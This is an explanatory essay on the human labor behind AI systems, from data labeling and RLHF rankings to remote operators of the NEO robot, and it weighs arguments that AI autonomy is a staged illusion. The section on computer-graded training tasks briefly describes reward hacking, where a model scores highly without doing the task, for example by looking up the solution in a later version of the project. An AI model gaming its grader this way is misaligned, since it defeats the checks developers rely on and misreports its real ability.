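# Hidden Human Labor Behind AI and What It Shows About AI Autonomy

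## How an AI system is made and run, and where people do the work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks that normally take human skill or judgment, such as recognizing an animal in a photograph or driving a car. Most are built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People produce, sort and label many of those examples. They also check the output of finished systems, and in some products they step in while the system is running. Companies sell many of these products as autonomous, but some scholars argue that the autonomy is a staged illusion. Judging this dispute requires knowing what work people do and when they do it.

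*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) describes a program that learns to identify pictures of dogs. Workers tag a large set of pictures as "dog" or "other", and the software adjusts until its answers match the tags. It can then classify untagged pictures without the workers. By contrast, NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, needed a remote operator for every chore when 1X launched it in October 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). The operator controlled the robot while watching the room through its cameras. Buyers don't see the operators, but 1X tells buyers about them. OODA Loop reported in 2026 that the company had still not specified which chores NEO would do alone at launch.

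Tagging dog pictures is training labor, work that people do before anyone uses the system and that has a lasting effect on the trained model. That effect is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that, together with the input, determine its output or the probabilities of its outputs. NEO's operator gives live human help, work that a person does while the system is performing a task and without which the task might fail.

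Two other common terms, data work and ghost work, don't specify when the work happens. Data work means producing, labeling, rating or checking the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) includes work done at any point in development or deployment, by users and developers as well as outsourced workers. Ghost work, a term from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri, is paid human work that users believe software is doing. A doctor who labels scans for a hospital's own research does data work but not ghost work, because patients don't think the doctor is a program. Workers in Madagascar did ghost work in real time when they watched video feeds for supposedly AI-powered security cameras, an example mentioned in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli,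 2023).

### From collected text to a base model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins with text that people mostly wrote for other reasons. The AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 5 on web pages gathered by its own crawler, public and licensed datasets, printed texts it acquired, user data, and material generated by other AI models, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The text alone comes to more than ten trillion tokens, each a word or part of a word.

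Developers then filter the data they have collected. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can examine how this was done. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers started with a pool of nine trillion tokens and produced a training mix of about six trillion, using software that removes duplicates and gives more weight to higher-quality documents. People wrote and tuned that software, but nobody read all the text. The essay *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* puts more emphasis on manual work at this stage, arguing that automatic filters miss subtle violations that human moderators have to catch. Both accounts can be true, since moderators may judge samples or difficult categories while software handles the bulk, and in both accounts people do this work before the system is used.

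Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, needs no labelers because the right answer is already in the text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this stage and two shorter ones that continue it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. The people involved were engineers who chose the data, ran the evaluations and restarted the process after crashes.

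The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but treats an instruction as text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a request for a recipe, it might well continue with a second request.

### Model answers and human rankings

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is the classic description of how this was done for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote some of the roughly 13,000 training prompts and composed the answers they thought an assistant should give. Training on these examples made the model more likely to produce similar answers.

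People still do this work, and some of it has become more elaborate. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former content marketer's experience on a project run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people there invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Machines now also write a good part of such material. Producing synthetic data for the later stages of Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million hours of chip time, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

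The next step is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning means letting a model make attempts, scoring them, and changing its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In RLHF, the scores are based on people's rankings of answers. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model produces two answers. Answer A advises rinsing the stain in cold water, covering it with salt and washing the shirt. Answer B discusses the chemistry of tannins for three paragraphs without explaining how to remove the stain. A rater reads both and ranks A higher.

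That choice goes into a dataset, which developers use to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Writing $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the numbers it gives the two answers, the probability it implies that a rater will prefer A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, the formula puts the chance of the rater choosing A at about 43%. This is a poor prediction, since the rater did choose A. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.85, and adjusts its weights to reduce the penalty. If the scores move to 1.5 and −0.5, the probability rises to 88% and the penalty falls to about 0.13. One pair teaches the model very little. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which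 yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts.

Raters take no part in the last step. The language model, here called the policy, writes new answers to prompts that carry no human labels (about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because heavy optimization against a reward model tends to produce answers that score higher than they should. The updated policy gives practical advice on stains more often, and perhaps on blocked drains too, though no rater saw the question about the drain. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh rankings of the new policy's answers.

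The effect was large for the amount of labor. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, with 175 billion. To check whether the smaller model had only picked up the tastes of the 40 people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues used a separate group of raters who had produced no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Human preference is still a rough measure, because the training raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

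Newer recipes often use fewer new human rankings. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing, freely available reward model for all the scoring, so it needed no new raters for this stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning models and for agents, which take many steps using tools. They go straight to training these models on tasks that a computer can grade.

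### Tasks that a computer grades

Such tasks give verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program computes. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI with input from 18 people in the industry, describe a task as having a prompt that sets an objective, an environment in which the model can act, and a grader. In a typical coding task, the environment holds a software project with a bug, the model edits the files, and the grader runs the project's tests. In an office task, the model might use an imitation of Excel to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change.

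People have to build the tasks, though no person judges the individual attempts. The builders work at specialist start-ups, at the AI companies themselves, and at data vendors such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human labels. A task on which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, gives no signal about which approach is better, so builders look for roughly one success in 64 or 128 tries. If nothing succeeds, an annotator may have to solve the task blind to prove that it is possible. Builders also check many times for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution in a later version of the same project. Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000.

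When no test can settle whether an answer is good, as with advertising copy, the grader may be another language model that applies a checklist. Professionals write the checklists, so they set the standard instead of judging each answer. 凤凰网 reports that this work is a large part of what AI companies now buy from firms like Mercor. All of this is training labor, and it has limits. Reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* points out, cannot reinforce one that the model never makes.

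### Testing, use and retraining

People test the model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging crowd workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations, and outside groups such as the AI safety researchers at METR ran others. Developers may use test results to change a model's weights, to decide whether to release it, or to decide what to block. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so one refuses more than the other.

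Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. The computer uses these weights to turn a user's message into a reply, one token at a time. Engineers keep the servers running, as they would for any online service, and the user decides what to ask. With an ordinary chatbot, nobody reads the reply before it reaches the user.

Some products use live human help. Tubaro and colleagues describe Julie Desk, a French service that scheduled meetings by email. Its software prepared each reply, and a human operator approved or corrected it before it was sent. Tubaro and colleagues also interviewed a transcriber who spent six months checking how well a virtual assistant had understood recordings of its users. The transcriber's corrections came too late to help those users but were used to improve later versions of the assistant. Both jobs involve reviewing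 a working system's output, and both would count as "verification" in the researchers' proposed scheme, but only the Julie Desk operators could change what the customer received.

Users also supply material for retraining. Anthropic states in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users give feedback, such as by clicking a thumbs-up button, or otherwise allow it. Williams and Miceli regard such clicks as unpaid labor that saves companies the cost of hiring people to rate answers. Users keep clicking for as long as the product is in use, and their ratings may change the weights of a later model but not the reply they rated.

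### Systems that depend on both kinds of labor

Driverless cars need people to label images for training. A labeler draws a rectangle around each pedestrian and vehicle in a picture of a street and picks a category for each rectangle. Sometimes software draws rough outlines first and the labeler only corrects them. For finer work, labelers assign every pixel to an object. During training, the vision model produces its own rectangles and categories for a labeled picture. A program measures how far they are from the labeler's and changes the weights to shrink the difference. After very many pictures, the model can find pedestrians in scenes that no labeler has seen. When a car later brakes for someone crossing the road, it uses the trained weights, and no labeler is involved.

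The same car may also rely on remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere during a trip. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* treats the labelers and the remote staff as parts of one hidden human infrastructure. That makes sense for a study of working conditions, but the car depends on the two groups at different times. If every labeler stopped work tonight, the cars on the road would recognize pedestrians just as well tomorrow, and only later versions would be worse. A car that needed advice during a trip would not get it if the remote staff stopped work.

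The same hour of work can provide live help and produce training data. NEO's operators wear virtual-reality headsets to steer the robot through chores, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes how those sessions also teach the robot's neural network. An operator who empties a household's dishwasher this way is also helping to train a robot that may one day do the job without an operator.

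## The argument that AI autonomy is a staged illusion

The claim that AI autonomy is an illusion grew out of research on unpaid work. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, professors of informatics, coined the word "heteromation" for systems that need human labor that is unpaid, poorly paid or unseen. Their 2014 paper, *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, describes a shift from automation that was designed to keep people out of nearly every step of a process to systems that return critical tasks to people, often customers.

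*Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017), by Ekbia and Nardi, describes the extraction of economic value from low-paid or unpaid labor. Many of its examples have little to do with AI. Shoppers scan their own groceries. Yelp, a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses, depends on its users to write them. Players of the online game League of Legends judge complaints about other players, and an algorithm then sets the punishment. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned about $2 an hour. Most of these examples involve no deception, since people know, for instance, that other users write Yelp's reviews.

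Nardi and Ekbia make the economic point most plainly in a 2017 blog post, *Automation and Heteromation*. The consulting firm McKinsey had ranked occupations by how much of the work existing technology could automate. Nardi and Ekbia objected that the ranking left out people who already worked alongside machines for little or no money, and they called the contest between AI and people "a false battle". A year later, in *From Form to Content* (2018), they accepted that algorithms were doing tasks that until recently had needed a human mind, such as finding new uses for existing drugs, which could roughly halve the time needed to develop a treatment. In these texts, heteromation is a claim about who gets paid, so it could be true even of a machine that does a great deal by itself.

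### A robot vacuum cleaner and a robot seal

*On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) applies the idea to robots and makes a bolder claim. It argues that robotics was following a pattern already familiar from other computing products. Someone promises that an invention will automate an activity, but the technology isn't good enough to do it. People then make up for its shortcomings as users, customers or cheap workers, and nobody acknowledges or rewards what they contribute.

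NEO's launch roughly fits the first three steps, though its maker told buyers about the operators. The pattern is incomplete because it has no step at which the technology improves and the people leave. Ekbia and Nardi came close to describing such a step in 2018, when they gave Uber's drivers as an example of heteromation and added that the company planned to replace them with automated vehicles.

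One of the 2015 paper's main examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its maker sells it as autonomous, but researchers who studied it in people's homes found that owners did significant work for it. Owners picked things up off the floor, moved some furniture, put barriers where the robot might get stuck, and freed it when it got stuck anyway.

The other is PARO, a robot baby seal with white fur over sensors that register touch, sound and hugging. Nursing homes use it with people who have dementia, and several studies found that it improved their mood and reduced stress. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, says it acts autonomously. Šabanović and two colleagues observed it in a public area of a nursing home in the United States. Residents often ignored the seal or hesitated to touch it, and most successful encounters began with encouragement from staff or relatives.

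Ekbia and colleagues use these examples to distinguish heteromation from what they call mixed autonomy. A robot with mixed autonomy does some tasks alone and relies on people for others, such as identifying an image. A heteromated system "is not ever actually autonomous, but always requires human mediation". They count both the Roomba and PARO as heteromated, arguing that a Roomba left alone won't clean the house and PARO won't improve anyone's health without people around it.

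The Roomba does not support this claim. An owner may make the job easier by clearing toys and cables off the floor beforehand, but the robot then turns at walls and avoids the stairs without anyone choosing its route. A human cleaner may also ask a family to pick up the toys first, and the cleaner still does the vacuuming. NEO's operator, by contrast, moved the robot's arms through each chore, and the work would have stopped if the operator had taken off the headset.

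Rescuing a stuck Roomba is different, because the owner has to step in during the run. Each rescue counts against the robot's operational autonomy, which is how far a system can carry out a task in its environment without live human help. This depends on the environment, since a Roomba may manage alone on a cleared floor but need rescuing every few minutes on a cluttered one. It is fair to say that it acts on its own within a narrow range of rooms, and the more preparation it needs, the narrower that range is. Preparation can even leave the machine little to do. A robot that can open a bottle only when an engineer has placed it exactly where the gripper will close has shown much less than one that finds a bottle on a crowded table.

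A Roomba stuck under a shelf has a navigation problem it can't solve alone, so it also fits the paper's account of partial autonomy better than its account of heteromation. Ekbia and colleagues describe robots with "sliding autonomy", which do what they can alone and ask for help when they can't, for instance with a difficult navigation problem.

The paper concedes most of a critic's point by calling the robot seal PARO "technically autonomous". The seal responds to stroking without an operator. It can't get a reluctant resident interested by itself, and the benefit to the resident depends on that interest. A therapy dog may also need a handler to introduce it to shy residents, but it still moves by itself. The observations also don't fully support the conclusion that PARO "always requires human mediation", since staff or relatives prompted most of the successful encounters, but not all,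 and residents did approach the seal unprompted, though rarely.

The PARO example matters to a nursing home deciding whether to buy the robotic seal. Researchers who measure residents' stress before and after a session may credit the robot with an improvement that came partly from the therapist, who asked questions, demonstrated the seal and drew people in. A home that bought PARO to employ fewer staff might not get the same improvement.

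### Fauxtomation and Potemkin AI

Taylor and Sadowski, writing for a wider public in 2018, put more weight on deception. In *The Automation Charade*, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor proposed the word "fauxtomation" for apparent automation that hides the people doing the work. Her first big example is a fast-food restaurant. When workers in the United States campaigned for a minimum wage of $15 an hour, Ed Rensi, a former head of McDonald's, warned that machines would replace them, and he later pointed to the company's new touchscreen kiosks as proof. In the promotional video for the kiosks, Taylor saw employees standing by and carrying meals to the tables while customers entered their own orders, which meant that the work of taking orders had passed from paid staff to unpaid customers.

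Taylor connects this with socialist feminist writing about housework, particularly Ruth Cowan's history of household technology. Electric irons and vacuum cleaners were supposed to reduce housework, but standards of cleanliness rose and women's chores multiplied. In both cases, calling something automation makes unpaid work look like no work at all. This doesn't depend on how clever the machine is, since it also happens with ordering kiosks, whose intelligence nobody overestimates.

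Taylor also argues that by overlooking content moderators, the public comes to believe that "machines are smarter than they really are". Hundreds of thousands of people view violent images and remove them from social media, though users may suppose that algorithms do this. Taylor's inference is reasonable for moderation software in 2018, when people did a large share of the judging, but it isn't a general measure of how smart machines are, and Taylor didn't offer one. In the conclusion, Taylor grants that machine learning has put a new range of jobs at risk, but says that people who talk of robots taking jobs credit technology with an agency it doesn't "(yet?)" have.

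In his 2018 essay *Potemkin AI*, published in Real Life, Jathan Sadowski, a researcher on technology and society, describes services that claim to run on advanced software but rely on people. The title refers to the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. Sadowski compares these services to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen presented in 1770 and after which Amazon's marketplace was later named. Before each exhibition, Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the audience a mass of gears, behind which a human chess master was hiding.

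Sadowski separates this from the more common complaint that AI is a "black box", whose owner conceals how it works. The owner of a Potemkin system gives a false account of how it works, as Kempelen did every time he opened the doors. The motive is usually money, because investors and customers pay more for software than for human workers. It can also be power, since people who believe a tireless machine is watching them may behave as though it were. Sadowski cites a newspaper report that teams of people in China were still sorting photographs by hand for systems that the police hoped AI would one day run.

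Sadowski thought that many AI products, but not all, were façades of this sort. The essay distinguishes the Mechanical Turk from Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the IBM and Google programs that beat leading players at chess and Go. The difference is that a person made the Turk's moves during the game, while a computer made Deep Blue's, even though IBM's engineers had put years of work into building it. Sadowski also calls Potemkin AI a placeholder that a company uses while it waits for the software to become good enough. That allows for the step missing from the 2015 pattern, in which a working machine replaces the people standing in for it.

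### From hidden workers to machines without agency

The examples so far mostly involve people who work while a service is running. Later writers wrote more about the labor used to train AI, and some drew conclusions from it about what AI is. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is by Adrienne Williams, Miceli and Gebru, researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver. They trace the modern industry to ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that researchers released in 2009 after workers on Mechanical Turk had labeled them. They also describe data labelers, content moderators, warehouse workers and people whom start-ups hired to impersonate chatbots. They write that machines with superintelligence and "their own agency and decision-making power" are far from reality, and that talk of them distracts from the workers.

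The essay mainly calls for support for workers who organize across borders, and the evidence of low pay and close surveillance is directly relevant to that demand but much less relevant to whether AI has agency. The essay asks journalists to stop describing machines as fully autonomous because underpaid workers build them, but how a machine was built and what it can do afterwards are different questions. The history the essay recounts illustrates this. In the contest that grew out of ImageNet, researchers trained and tested their models on the same labeled dataset, and the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. The labels were necessary for that result, but they can't explain why AlexNet did so much better than its rivals.

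According to Williams and colleagues, every violent video kept off a platform has been checked by either a human moderator or an automated system that learned from moderators' decisions. This combines two different situations. A human moderator watched the video itself, whereas the automated system may have blocked a video nobody watched, based on what people decided after watching similar ones.

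Scholars still make this argument, and recent versions differ in how far they go. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply Ekbia and Nardi's term to AI in general, with examples ranging from training self-driving cars to moderating misinformation. They argue that platforms such as Mechanical Turk create "an illusion of machinic intelligence" by keeping the workers out of sight. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has quoted, they say that hidden labor "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". The word "animates" suggests that the machine, like a puppet, moves only when someone moves it. That fits a robot with a remote operator, but it's a poor description of a model that keeps working after its labelers have finished.

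Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization also treat AI as a whole as heteromation. Their 2026 article, *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, covers the training of language models, remote help for vehicles, and medical diagnosis. In medicine, people label scans to train diagnostic software, and doctors check its recommendations. Expert labeling makes the software more accurate, but companies often save money by giving the work to crowd workers without medical training. Rani and Williams also warn of "automation bias", the tendency of doctors to rely on the software too much. This bias is a good reason to worry about patients, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the software's independence is a fiction, because a doctor who approves recommendations without examining them closely is leaving the judgment to the software.

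Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an essay by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, makes the argument most bluntly. It says that the machine autonomy in the headlines "is not a real feature. It is a performance". It then argues that whether machines are really autonomous matters less than whose work makes them seem so. This is odd, because the essay has already answered the first question by flatly denying that the autonomy is real. The denial also goes far beyond the evidence, which comes mainly from robots in development and on demonstration stages.

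Others are more careful and accept that some automation is real. In *AI's AURA*, Vora and Atanasoski (2026) discuss Tesla's Optimus robots, which people were controlling when they served drinks at a company event in 2024. They call remote operation "a production technique for the appearance of agency", meaning that the guest meets a single character, "the robot", even when people elsewhere are doing part of the performance. That description can fit a machine that does some of the work itself, and they accept that knowledge work is becoming automatable. In *Automation Is a Myth*, Munn states that "myth" doesn't mean automated technologies don't exist. For Munn, the myth is that automation transforms all work everywhere, when the changes have been piecemeal and have affected some groups much more than others.

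### Four premises and three conclusions

These writers don't set their argument out step by step, and few of them hold every part of it. Put together, their texts yield four premises:

1. AI systems would not function without work that people do, such as labeling data, moderating content, preparing rooms and steering robots.
2. The people who do this work get little or no pay or credit for it.
3. Companies present the systems as working without these people.
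4. A system that needs human work in order to function does not act on its own.

The mildest conclusion is that companies deny workers the pay and credit they deserve. It follows from premises 1 and 2 and the moral assumption that people whose work a product needs should share fairly in what it earns. Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* that calling an AI system a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to the people behind it, and that "tool" would be more accurate and fairer.

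Premise 2 holds better for some workers than for others. It is true of the labelers and moderators whom Williams and colleagues describe, some of whom earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. It is less convincing for a Roomba owner, who tidies the floor and gets a clean carpet in return, or for gamers, who, as Ekbia and colleagues accept, find the activity stimulating. The conclusion does not depend on how capable the machines are, and it would stand even if a finished system never needed a person again. A company may go on earning money from a labeler's work for years after it last paid the labeler, which, if anything, strengthens the case for better pay.

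The second conclusion, that companies misdescribe their products, depends on premises 1 and 3 but not premise 2. A company that hid its operators would still be misleading customers even if it paid those operators highly. The charge has to be proved for each product, because companies differ in what they tell people. 1X disclosed NEO's operators, and Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence". The charge also depends on what a buyer would take "autonomous" to mean. In an advertisement for a robot, it normally means that nobody is operating the robot. A hidden operator makes that claim false, but a labeler who finished work last year does not. The labeler's work would contradict a different claim, that the robot had learned everything without human help.

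Some companies also use the word "AI" for products that contain hardly any. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of 2,830 European AI start-ups by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found that 40% made no meaningful use of AI. This supports the charge that companies misdescribe their products, but it doesn't show that people were secretly doing the work, since ordinary software could have done it.

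The third conclusion, that the systems do not act on their own, is a much stronger claim. It depends on premise 4, which the writers rarely state and almost never defend. The closest they come to defending it is the 2015 paper's discussion of the Roomba and PARO. But "needs human work in order to function" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the system needs live human help or only that someone must have worked on it beforehand.

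If the argument requires someone to be working while the AI system runs, premise 4 is reasonable, at least where that person makes the decisions. The man hidden in the Mechanical Turk's cabinet played the chess, not the machine. But premise 1 is then true of only some AI systems and has to be checked for each one. If work done beforehand is enough, premise 1 is true of practically every AI system, but premise 4 becomes hard to believe. It would mean that a program trained to recognize dogs isn't really sorting photographs, even when the people who labeled its training pictures are no longer working, and that Deep Blue didn't choose its own moves. The argument looks strong when a reader counts earlier work in premise 1 but thinks only of someone making the decisions during operation in premise 4.

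Ekbia and colleagues describe PARO as one part of a larger system that includes the nursing home's staff, and they could reply that it is this larger system they consider not autonomous. Researchers may draw the boundary there, and it's probably the right place for a study of care or working conditions. The claim is then true, because a therapy program that depends on nurses isn't autonomous. But it is then a claim about the therapy program, and it can be true even if the seal moves its head without anyone's help.

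## What "autonomy" means in labor research and in AI safety

The disagreement over whether PARO is autonomous is partly about what the word means. Philosophers, engineers, and researchers on labor and AI safety use it in at least five senses, and human work counts against a system's autonomy in only some of them.

Whether a coding agent is autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing and running software. Suppose a programmer asks one at six in the evening to find out why a payroll program miscounts overtime, gives it the project's files and a way to run commands, and goes home. The agent reads the code, changes a function and runs the project's tests, two of which fail. It reads the error messages, then finds and corrects another file that rounds hours differently. By midnight every test passes, and nobody has looked at the screen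 since six.

| Meaning of "autonomy" | Does training labor bear on it? | Does live human help bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational autonomy: the system can do a task without live human help | Only indirectly. It affects what the system can do, but the system doesn't need those workers during the task | Yes. The more help a task requires, the less autonomy the system has |
| Independence from the designer's knowledge: the system relies on what it has learned, not on what its makers built in | Yes, though how much depends on whether training counts as the system's own experience | Not much. Advice during a task is new information, not something built in |
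| Self-sufficiency: the system needs nobody for power, repair or data | Yes, if it needs new data to stay useful | Yes, and so does all the upkeep between tasks |
| Personal or moral autonomy: someone governs their own life by their own values | Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of a person's values matters | Not by itself. People can take advice and still govern themselves |
| Granted status: people treat the system as answerable for what it does | Only if knowing about the workers changes whom people hold answerable | Only if knowing about the helpers changes whom people hold answerable |

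### Acting without live help

The agent did the payroll job with full operational autonomy, and most recent writing on AI safety and governance uses "autonomy" in roughly this sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act "without external direction or control". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user. Neither definition covers how the system learned to do its work.

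A program can run without help and still have very little autonomy. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) give the example of software that prints the first hundred prime numbers, where the programmer has set every step in advance. They therefore add that an autonomous system's course of action must depend on conditions at the time it runs. They also describe a trading program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on the designers' criteria. If two companies tie, one version asks the user to choose. Another picks the first alphabetically, which makes it more autonomous but doesn't improve its choices.

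Researchers have long ranked machines by how much they leave to people, beginning with a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents and name each after the user's role. Their example at every level is an agent with the same model and tools, preparing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An "operator" plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes documents. A "collaborator" divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A "consultant" gives advice while the agent leads, and an "approver" only supplies passwords or confirms important steps. An "observer" can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

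The agent is equally capable at every level, and the levels differ only in how much the developers chose to involve the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organizations build for their own use, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, includes one with a "consultant" level, where the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person asks it to.

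Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which leaves out hidden workers. A customer of Julie Desk, the French scheduling service, could get a meeting scheduled just by asking for one. If raters looked only at the customer, the service would score near the top of the scale, even though an operator checked every email before it went out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's phrase "external direction or control" would cover the operator.

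Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, adapted from one for driverless cars, runs from A.0 for no autonomy to A.5 for full autonomy. They give Waymo's driverless cars A.4 even though the cars may request human help in unusual situations, since A.4 requires independence only in certain circumstances. They give AlphaGo only A.3 because people had to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it followed tournament rules. This seems too low, because none of those people helped it choose a move. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention that AlphaGo learned from professional players' games, but they don't count that against its autonomy.

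The top level of such scales is very demanding. An A.5 system would do every task without oversight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think developers generally shouldn't aim for that. *Defining AI Agents* states that most agents are not fully autonomous, but an agent can fall short of full autonomy and still do long, difficult jobs unaided.

### Taking the help away

Evaluators can measure operational autonomy by removing live human help and seeing how much worse the system does. Suppose two coding agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks with an engineer on call. Without the engineer, the first completes 76 and the second completes 15. The agents scored the same with help even though the second needed the engineer for most of its successes and the first hardly needed one.

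Feng and colleagues propose a version of this test that they call assisted evaluation. The evaluators choose a pass mark and run the agent with no help. If it passes, it gets the highest autonomy level. If it fails, they run it again with a person, or another AI system, who only approves or rejects what it proposes. If it fails again, the helper starts giving advice and does more in each round until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass. An agent at the lowest level would need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level where the evaluators expect it to pass.

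An agent working alone may fail because it stops to ask permission, for instance to install software, and nobody answers. Saying yes takes no knowledge of the task, so if the agent passes once the evaluators grant such permissions in advance, it had the skill and lacked only the authority. This also matters for safety because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can make money after one simple approval poses a similar risk to one that needs no approval.

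For a fair comparison, evaluators have to keep the tasks, the tools and the preparation of the environment the same and remove everyone who helps, including staff the seller doesn't mention. They also need to look beyond the average score. If a person steps in on one car trip in a thousand, removing that person barely changes the share of completed trips, but the one failure could be a fatal crash.

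This test doesn't measure how much training labor contributed to a system, because the effects of that labor stay in the weights. To measure this contribution, researchers would have to train another model without the data workers' work and compare the two.

### What the designers put in and what the system learned

The source of an agent's knowledge does matter to autonomy as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook since 1995. They hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own experience. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes the textbook's requirement that a truly autonomous agent should operate successfully "in a wide variety of environments, given sufficient time to adapt".

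Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future Roomba with a camera that learns from its owner's complaint after it sucks up a piece of Lego. Another Roomba might avoid Lego because its programmer wrote a rule against picking it up. Both leave the bricks on the floor without help, so they have the same operational autonomy in this respect. By the textbook's standard, the one that learned is more autonomous, even though it learned from a person. Under that standard, only what the makers built in reduces a machine's autonomy.

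The standard is harder to apply to a language model because the answer depends on when the model's own experience begins. If it begins with training, it includes the text people wrote and the answers they ranked, although developers selected both. If it begins when the payroll agent starts work, everything in the agent's weights is prior knowledge. The agent still showed some independence that night, because it discovered the rounding problem from the error messages and changed its approach. It wouldn't necessarily retain this lesson the next day, because its weights did not change.

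Labor researchers could therefore argue that training labor reduces a system's autonomy in this sense. Their argument would depend on how well the system can correct or go beyond what people gave it, not on whether those people were hidden or badly paid.

### Dependence on upkeep

*The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The payroll agent was largely self-directed that night but barely self-sufficient. It depended on technicians to maintain its servers and on other people to keep the electricity on. The model will also go out of date unless its developer gathers new data.

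Critics sometimes treat such dependence as a reason to doubt that a machine acts by itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Artificial intelligence* describes robots that seem to walk around and make decisions independently but take a great deal of labor to store and work on. This raises the question of whether they are autonomous agents or "dependent extensions" of human capabilities. Johnson and Verdicchio similarly stress in *AI Anxiety* that AI "always and only operates in combination with people and social institutions".

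But a robot that needs technicians all week may still cross a room without anyone steering it. The technicians matter a great deal when estimating what the robot costs to run or how long it would last without them, but maintaining a robot is different from controlling its movements.

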